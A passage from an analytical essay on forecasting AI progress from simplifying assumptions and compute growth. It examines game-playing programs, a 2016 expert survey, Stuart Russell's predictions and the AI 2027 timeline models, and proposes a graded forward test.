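| 1,000 times | 7.5 years | 5.0 years | 4.3 years | 2.9 years |
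| 1,000,000 times | 15.1 years | 10.0 years | 8.6 years | 5.8 years |

The growth rates correspond to real annual trends in chip sales (2.5-fold), training compute (fivefold, with a plausible range of four to six) and effective compute (10.7-fold). Using the effective compute figure assumes that better algorithms help equally whether or not the simplifying assumption has been removed.

If removing one assumption multiplies the compute required by 1,000 and removing another multiplies that total by 1,000 again, their delays add up to about 10 years with compute growing fourfold a year. But this holds only if the two difficulties don't interact. Hidden information makes it harder to deal with other agents, for example, so removing both assumptions could require more than a million times the compute. Russell's remark about a thousandfold gain doesn't give a value for m, since it wasn't about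 how much compute it takes to remove an assumption.

m is rarely known in advance, because measuring it requires a method that succeeds on both versions of the task, and once such a method exists, somebody has already removed the assumption. The value of m also depends on the method. With fourfold annual growth in compute, opening a 100-press combination lock with no hints would become feasible 40 years after opening a 20-press one. If a display shows progress, the additional presses require almost no extra compute.

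Sometimes the obstacle is something other than compute, such as data. A reader of Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that her framework can handle this, because a forecaster can enter a higher compute requirement and adjust how quickly it falls. That works when compute can substitute for data, as when OpenAI trained its robot hand in thousands of simulated worlds. It works less well for washing dishes, because more chips won't provide the missing recordings of what fingers feel. In such cases, the forecast date has little to do with the real obstacle.

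### What the game programs cost

Game programs allow a rough test of whether researchers removed assumptions with more compute or with better algorithms. For example, the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games of about 200 moves. It looked ahead 1,600 times before each move, and each look-ahead took about 34 billion operations, so its training took about

29 million × 200 × 1,600 × 34 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations.

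The other figures in the table are similar estimates from reported games, hardware, running times or costs. Most could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and those for Pluribus and Ataraxos are rougher.

| Program | Main assumptions of Go that its game lacks | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days (2017) | None | 3 × 10²² |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days (2017) | None | 3 × 10²³ |
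| AlphaZero, for Go (2017) | None | 5 × 10²² |
| Pluribus, six-player poker (2019) | Everything is visible; one opponent | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 (2019) | Everything is visible; a short horizon; the world waits | 7 × 10²² |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II (2019) | Everything is visible; a short horizon; the world waits | 6 × 10²² |
| Ataraxos, Stratego (2025) | Everything is visible | About 10²¹ |

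Removing more assumptions doesn't always take more compute. Pluribus played poker, with hidden cards and five opponents, using at least tens of thousands of times less compute than AlphaZero used for Go. This comparison isn't controlled, because the games also differ in size and the programs differ in how well they played. Comparisons within one game, or between similar programs, are more informative.

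In poker, Libratus used about 15 million hours of processor time to beat specialists at the two-player game. Pluribus used 12,400 hours, about 1/1,200 as much, to beat professionals at the six-player game. With m = 1/1,200 and fourfold annual growth, the formula gives a delay of minus five years, so the six-player result should have come first. It came two years later, after Brown and Sandholm had found a way to search only a limited distance ahead. This new algorithm reduced the computation needed, and Pluribus also had the easier goal of beating professionals consistently rather than approximating an equilibrium.

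Similarly, in Stratego, Sokota and colleagues put the cost of training Ataraxos at a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier efforts had cost millions without matching the best human players. The clearest case is MuZero, which had to learn the rules that AlphaZero was given, yet played Go slightly better with a smaller network. So m was probably close to 1 for the assumption that the rules are known.

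Dota 2 is the best example of removing simplifying assumptions with compute. OpenAI scaled up PPO, an existing algorithm, until it could handle hidden information and games of about 45 minutes. But the first successful program used more compute than the task needed. Berner and colleagues trained a second program from scratch with the final setup, using about a fifth of the compute, and it beat the original in 98% of games.

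### Larger boards

Compute forecasts work much better when a problem gets bigger but its assumptions stay the same. Andy Jones studied such a case in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from three by three to nine by nine. At every size, the board is fully visible, the rules are known and there is one opponent, although games on larger boards are somewhat longer.

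Jones found that he could calculate how much compute a program needed from the board size and the desired level of play. Each one-step increase in board size required about seven times as much compute for perfect play. By the formula, that is a delay of 1.4 years if compute grows fourfold a year. If the pattern continued, perfect play on a thirteen-by-thirteen board would need 7⁴, or about 2,400, times as much compute as on a nine-by-nine board, and would become feasible 5.6 years later.

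The programs also improved smoothly. Doubling a program's compute let it beat its earlier version about two-thirds of the time. Jones cautioned that this might be peculiar to Hex, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. Like Hex, both are two-player games in which players see the whole board, so these results don't show what happens when researchers remove a simplifying assumption.

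A forecaster could measure that by training programs on Hex and on Dark Hex, in which players can't see each other's stones, and comparing how much compute each game needs at several board sizes. If the ratio followed a steady pattern on small boards, the forecaster could use it to estimate m for larger boards before anyone had trained on them. The estimate would apply only to that training method, and a better algorithm could make it obsolete.

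Jones also found that a program can make up for less training by searching longer before each move. Training has to prepare the program for every position it might face, while a search only has to deal with the current one. A forecaster who tracks only training compute will therefore miss some of the improvement in agents. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

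### Dates or abilities

Compute can at least be measured by counting operations. When Filan asked Cotra why she had not simply extrapolated from what AI could do in the past, she replied that people can't agree on what to measure. She had heard that AI was a thousand years away because it had automated only 0.1% of jobs, and that it was a few years away because it had solved vision, hearing, language and movement and only needed to combine them.

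Her objection applies to a list of assumptions if a forecaster counts them and extrapolates the total. Comparing sets of assumptions avoids the problem but gives no dates. Compute trends do give dates, but a hospital or a haulage company can't work out from a date for "transformative AI" which jobs machines will be able to do by then.

The approaches are most useful together when a forecaster can name the task and the missing assumption, and has measured m on smaller versions of the problem. If m is unknown, the forecaster can still use the formula to test someone else's forecast. For example, if compute grows fivefold a year, anyone who expects that growth to produce household robots within two years is assuming that working in unfamiliar homes takes no more than 25 times the compute used for current successes.

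Extrapolation can be very accurate when the task stays fixed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards in their 1995 textbook. Extending that trend correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. But nobody could have used the chess trend to predict that programs would need another eleven years to win a match against professionals at two-player limit poker.

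## How well would the approach have forecast the past?

Unlike the trend in chess ratings, a list of simplifying assumptions should at least have predicted that AI would master chess before poker, as it did. Chess keeps every assumption that poker keeps and at least one more.

### Twelve games in order

The table extends this check to twelve games. It gives the date when a program first played at or near the level of the best human players or, for Atari, first beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. The coding, like the list of assumptions, is a reconstruction.

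| Game | Program | Date | Assumptions of chess that the game lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | TD-Gammon | 1992 | Certain outcomes |
| Checkers | Chinook | 1994 | None |
| Chess | Deep Blue | 1997 | None |
| Limit poker, two players | Polaris | 2008 | Everything is visible; certain outcomes |
| Go | AlphaGo | March 2016 | None |
| No-limit poker, two players | Libratus | January 2017 | Everything is visible; certain outcomes |
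| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | April 2019 | Everything is visible; certain outcomes; a short horizon; the world waits |
| No-limit poker, six players | Pluribus | July 2019 | Everything is visible; certain outcomes; one opponent |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar | October 2019 | Everything is visible; a short horizon; the world waits |
| Go, without the rules | MuZero | November 2019 | Known rules |
| Atari (no opponent) | Agent57 | March 2020 | Known rules; a short horizon; the world waits |
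| Stratego | DeepNash | 2022 | Everything is visible |

Twelve games make 66 pairs, and the ranking rule covers 38 of them. In 28 of those 38 (74%), AI succeeded first at the game that keeps more simplifying assumptions. The rule can't rank Atari against any other game in the table, because Atari is easier in one way, having no opponent, but harder in others.

The rule got 28 of the 38 pairs right, while guessing would get about half. Randomly shuffling the dates of the eleven games that the rule can rank would produce a score this good roughly one time in fifteen. The chance would be one in several hundred if the pairs were unrelated, but they reuse the same few games. Half of the successes also come from checkers and chess, which programs mastered in the 1990s, before almost everything else in the table.

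### Backgammon, limit poker and Stratego

In four of the ten failures, AI mastered a smaller game before a larger one. It mastered backgammon before checkers, chess and Go, although backgammon has dice, and limit poker before Go, although poker has hidden cards. Two-player limit poker has about 10¹⁴ decision points, while a Go board allows about 10¹⁷² arrangements of stones. The ranking rule applies only to problems that are otherwise alike, so one could exclude these cases because the games differ so much in size. That would also exclude many of the successes, such as the comparison of chess with the much larger StarCraft.

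Go and two-player no-limit poker are the closest to a matched pair. They are similar in size, since this form of poker has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, but only Go is fully observable. AI beat top professionals at Go first, as the approach predicts, but did the same at poker only ten months later. If hidden information had been a major obstacle in itself, the gap should have been longer.

Another five failures involve Stratego. The only simplifying assumption it removes is full visibility, yet AI succeeded at it later than at three forms of poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, which all remove that assumption and others. Part of the reason is that Stratego has too many possible hidden arrangements for the methods that worked for poker. It probably also got less attention, since StarCraft has a much larger following. Differences in the standard of play don't explain the delay, since AlphaStar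 in StarCraft II and DeepNash in Stratego both reached an expert level. Computing power was not the main obstacle either, since Ataraxos later beat the best Stratego player at little cost.

The last failure, Dota 2 before StarCraft II, means little. Two companies were working at the same time and finished six months apart.

The order of successes also depends on what researchers choose to work on. Research teams often choose their next game because it lacks a simplifying assumption that held in the last one. If they attempt tasks in that order, they will tend to succeed in that order, even if the later tasks are no harder. That order would then support Russell's claim about how researchers proceed, but not the claim about which tasks are difficult.

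Adding ARC-AGI-3 to the table would make the score worse. Its puzzles have unknown rules but no opponent, so the rule ranks them as easier than both MuZero's version of Go and the Atari games, yet AI systems mastered the puzzles more than six years after those games. Adding unlimited practice to the list of simplifying assumptions removes both failures, because the rule can then no longer rank either pair. But a forecaster who changes the list after every failure can make the rule fit any history.

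### What researchers expected in 2016

Old forecasts are a better test because nobody can adjust them afterwards. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, conducted in May and June 2016. It covered 32 milestones, and each researcher saw only a few. A milestone was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to (exact wording in AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016).

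The table compares eight of the forecasts with what happened.

| Milestone | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Still not achieved in January 2022 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in July 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | Early 2022 | A robot folded for over two hours in November 2025, which doesn't establish its speed |
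| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in October 2019, using lists of units |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | Agent57 beat the benchmark in March 2020 |
| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes | Late 2028 | GPT-6 Astra passed a similar test, ARC-AGI-3, in September 2026 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | Early 2034 | Apparently still open |
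| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | Early 2050 | AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad |

The Olympiad result comes from *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The Olympiad is for school pupils and the Putnam is for undergraduates, but the date forecast for the Putnam was almost certainly more than twenty years too late.

The largest error concerns the Putnam, which keeps all four main assumptions: the problems are in full view, the rules of logic are known, the contest lasts six hours and nobody interferes. The forecast for StarCraft, which lacks several of these assumptions, was off by a few years at most. If the researchers had misjudged how hard it is to remove the assumptions, their largest errors should instead have come where most of the assumptions were missing.

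The longer list does somewhat better. AI was early at Atari, where a program could practise without limit, and at mathematics, where a computer can check many answers and people have written down many examples. It was late at laundry, which has none of these advantages. But the list doesn't explain why AI was also late at Angry Birds, which has one player, a full view of the screen and unlimited practice. The researchers expected AI to master it before any of their other milestones. The game may have attracted less effort, since the milestone came from a small academic competition.

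The Go milestone tests the practice assumption most directly. Grace and colleagues told respondents that Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 games. The three-day version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million, about a hundred times as many. Respondents expected to wait 17.6 years for an AI that could play champion-level Go with as little practice as a human gets, so they evidently thought this limit would make the task very hard.

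### Scoring the experts

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded all 32 milestones with the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19, or 0.21 after Levermore changed two verdicts, one of them on StarCraft, in a corrected version.

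Levermore then randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones, which produced a score of 0.31. The researchers therefore knew something about which abilities would come first. A list of assumptions is of little use to a forecaster unless it orders tasks better than a survey does. Levermore also found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

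The grades depend heavily on the grader. Levermore judged that ten of the milestones had become feasible by February 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted only two, poker and Atari, by the start of 2022. The extra year explains some of the difference, but different standards of proof probably explain more.

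The forecasts also depend on how the questions are worded and how the answers are combined. Zhang and colleagues combined the same 2016 answers about Atari differently and got late 2033 instead of early 2025. Grace (2017) reports that the median respondent considered either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks more likely than not to be achieved within ten years, depending on whether respondents were asked for a date or a probability.

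Researchers did revise their views quickly. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the expected date for the Putnam milestone was 29 years earlier than the date expected in 2016. But the new respondents, surveyed five or six months before DeepMind announced Agent57, still expected the Atari milestone in 2024.

### Russell's missing breakthroughs

Russell's own forecasts are harder to grade. In *Human Compatible* he named several breakthroughs that general AI would need: understanding language, learning cumulatively, discovering new kinds of action and managing its own thinking. These are abilities of an agent rather than features of a task, but a forecaster can track them in much the same way.

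In 2020 an online commenter suggested that AlphaStar might have shown that hidden information would not be a problem, and asked whether GPT-3 had shown the same for language, since it could do simple arithmetic. Both suggestions were premature. GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic, and no program beat the best player of Stratego, a hidden-information game, until 2025. But language models have improved so much since GPT-3 that it would be hard to keep language on the list. Recent ones can follow written instructions to complete a software job that would take a person a week.

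The other three items are less clear:

- **Cumulative learning.** GPT-6 Astra builds up notes as it works out a game, but it normally starts the next job with the same neural network. Its developers have to retrain it before experience can change the network.
- **New kinds of action.** Russell meant that a machine should invent useful high-level steps for itself. Language models can plan with steps such as "write the tests", but they inherited most of that vocabulary from human writing.
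- **Managing one's own thinking.** Reasoning models can spend longer on harder problems. But agents also give up early, or carry on with a plan after seeing evidence against it.

A generous grader might cross off all four and a strict one only language, because Russell set no standard for passing.

His dated forecasts have a similar problem. He expected a simplified form of language understanding within the decade, and language models achieved it years early. In *Human Compatible* he suggested that superintelligent AI would take about eighty years, or until roughly the end of the century, and called this more conservative than the typical researcher's view. His 2020 warning that deep learning would stall after perhaps another decade can't be checked until about 2030.

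Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a February podcast, reports that Russell still considered general AI several major breakthroughs away and thought that scaling had hidden the limits of current methods. Yet the introduction to his interview in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) says he will explain why AI could soon replace top managers. In 2020, he had included chief executives among his examples of those machines might outdo once researchers had dropped every assumption on his list. He may see no conflict, since breakthroughs can come soon, but without dates or probabilities nobody can tell which developments would prove him wrong.

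### Adding months for each gap

The closest thing to a forecast that derives a date from removed assumptions is the "benchmarks and gaps" model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI begins to automate AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used the model in *Timelines Forecast* to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

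Lifland and Jurkovic started with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks that METR built, and estimated when AI would match the best human on it. RE-Bench tasks are self-contained and scored automatically. They then listed the ways in which real work is harder and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, it would take to overcome each difference. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

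| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Nearest simplifying assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 | The horizon is short |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 | None: a bigger problem of the same type |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 | Scoring is automatic; the objective is known |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | None: a bigger problem of the same type |
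| A company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Practice is unlimited, loosely |
| Greater speed and lower cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 | None |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 | Whatever the list left out |

Each milestone keeps the difficulties of the one before and adds another, so the sequence follows the ranking rule, with an estimate in months for each step. The median estimates add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The model shortens these times by assuming that AI will speed up AI research. Its median dates were 2028, 2027 and 2032 respectively, and a revised version in May 2025 moved Lifland's to 2030.

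Jurkovic based part of the estimate for missing feedback on METR's messiness data. The best score on messier tasks of under an hour was about 60%, from a model released in February 2025. An earlier model had passed that score on cleaner tasks in November 2023, so the lag was 15 months. For longer tasks it was seven months. This is a good way to estimate how much delay an assumption leaves out, because it uses the performance of existing systems. But the resulting estimate of three months also relied on judgments that about half of the gap would already have closed by the time AI could handle very long projects, and that training on easily checked tasks might carry over to other work.

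Evidence from 2026 suggests that the estimate was too optimistic. GPT-6 Astra's time horizons for METR's software tasks and for freelance projects differ by about four doublings, or 14 months of progress at the recent pace, although part of the gap comes from work with images and sound. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks that would take people years, provided the results were cheap and easy to check. So Lifland and Jurkovic were right to list missing feedback, but FutureSearch's estimate of 18 months looks closer.

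### Critics of the model

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous critic titotal examined the model's code. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered themselves and never used the curve. The curve also depended on a guess about the highest score AI could reach. They chose 2.0, but with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never have reached the 1.5 they required. The forecasters later agreed that the model could plausibly do without RE-Bench.

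titotal had less to say about the gaps, because that part of the model is fairly simple. The main problem, in titotal's view, was that they were guesses about technology that didn't exist yet, so nobody had a good way to check them. That is a serious weakness in a forecast whose main purpose is to add up such guesses. Lifland's 80% range for the missing-feedback gap alone ran from 0.8 to 45 months.

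*Comments on AI 2027* objects more generally that people are bad at guessing what a task requires and discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A reply on the same page accepts that people once made this mistake about chess, but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the final goal. The row for "anything else" allows for undiscovered gaps, but the forecaster has to guess their size too.

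### From gaps to direct measurement

The next model by the same authors, the AI Futures Model, mostly stopped estimating gaps separately. It originally extended METR's time horizons until they reached the level needed for an "automated coder", meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that this had a large weakness, because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

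In August 2026 they switched their preferred measure to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is therefore

5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months,

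which gives May 2028. This approach doesn't need a list of obstacles, because engineers' real work already includes hidden context, vague goals and colleagues. The disadvantage is that the result can't show which obstacle is holding AI back. It also depends on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which may be too high.

The forecasts have moved both later and earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of the year. By August, after he had taken other evidence into account, it was November 2027. Halstead's median was then January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They also estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

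Less than three months later they changed their minds again, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, largely because of AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to an effect that large by November. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

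Their new date is roughly the year in the original scenario, but this doesn't show that the gap model was right, because they reached the date using a different method and the target has changed from a superhuman coder to an automated coder and then to a superhuman researcher. None of the three exists yet. The forecasters considered several explanations for the August model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

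### A fair forward test

Several groups already publish forecasts and grade them later. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people on questions fixed in advance. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its yearly predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because it would be excellent for long shots but poor for near certainties.

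A test of forecasting by removed assumptions could work as follows:

1. The forecasters publish a dated list of assumptions and don't change it. Anyone who thinks of another assumption starts a new list with its own record.
2. Testers build matched tasks that differ in one assumption, such as a shop problem with the demand figures supplied and the same problem without them. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.
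3. For every task, they specify the required success rate, the permitted aids and the number of fresh examples on which a system must succeed.
4. The forecasters give a probability that AI will pass each version by a certain date, and a probability that it will pass the simpler version first.
5. Testers run the same leading models on every task every three months, and people who made no forecasts judge the results.
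6. The testers calculate Brier scores and compare them with those of experts who never saw the list and of a simple extrapolation of time horizons.

The regular testing makes the dates depend much less on which problems happened to attract a large team. A program that plays Stratego exists only if somebody decides to build it, but testers can give a general-purpose model any task they like. Robots would still need separate treatment, because few can attempt the same range of tasks.

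The comparison with other forecasters matters more than the score, because a forecaster can score well just by being optimistic if leading models improve quickly on everything. The list is useful only if people who have it forecast better than people who don't.

If the ranking rule is right 75% of the time, as in the table of games, the test would also need about two dozen unrelated pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the rule from coin tossing at the usual 5% significance level. AI must not yet be able to do either version in a pair, and it must master the two at noticeably different times. With models improving this fast, AI might master both versions in many pairs between one round of testing and the next. Planned Obsolescence (2026) describes software forecasts, made on 14 January 2026 for the whole year, that their author considered much too conservative within weeks.
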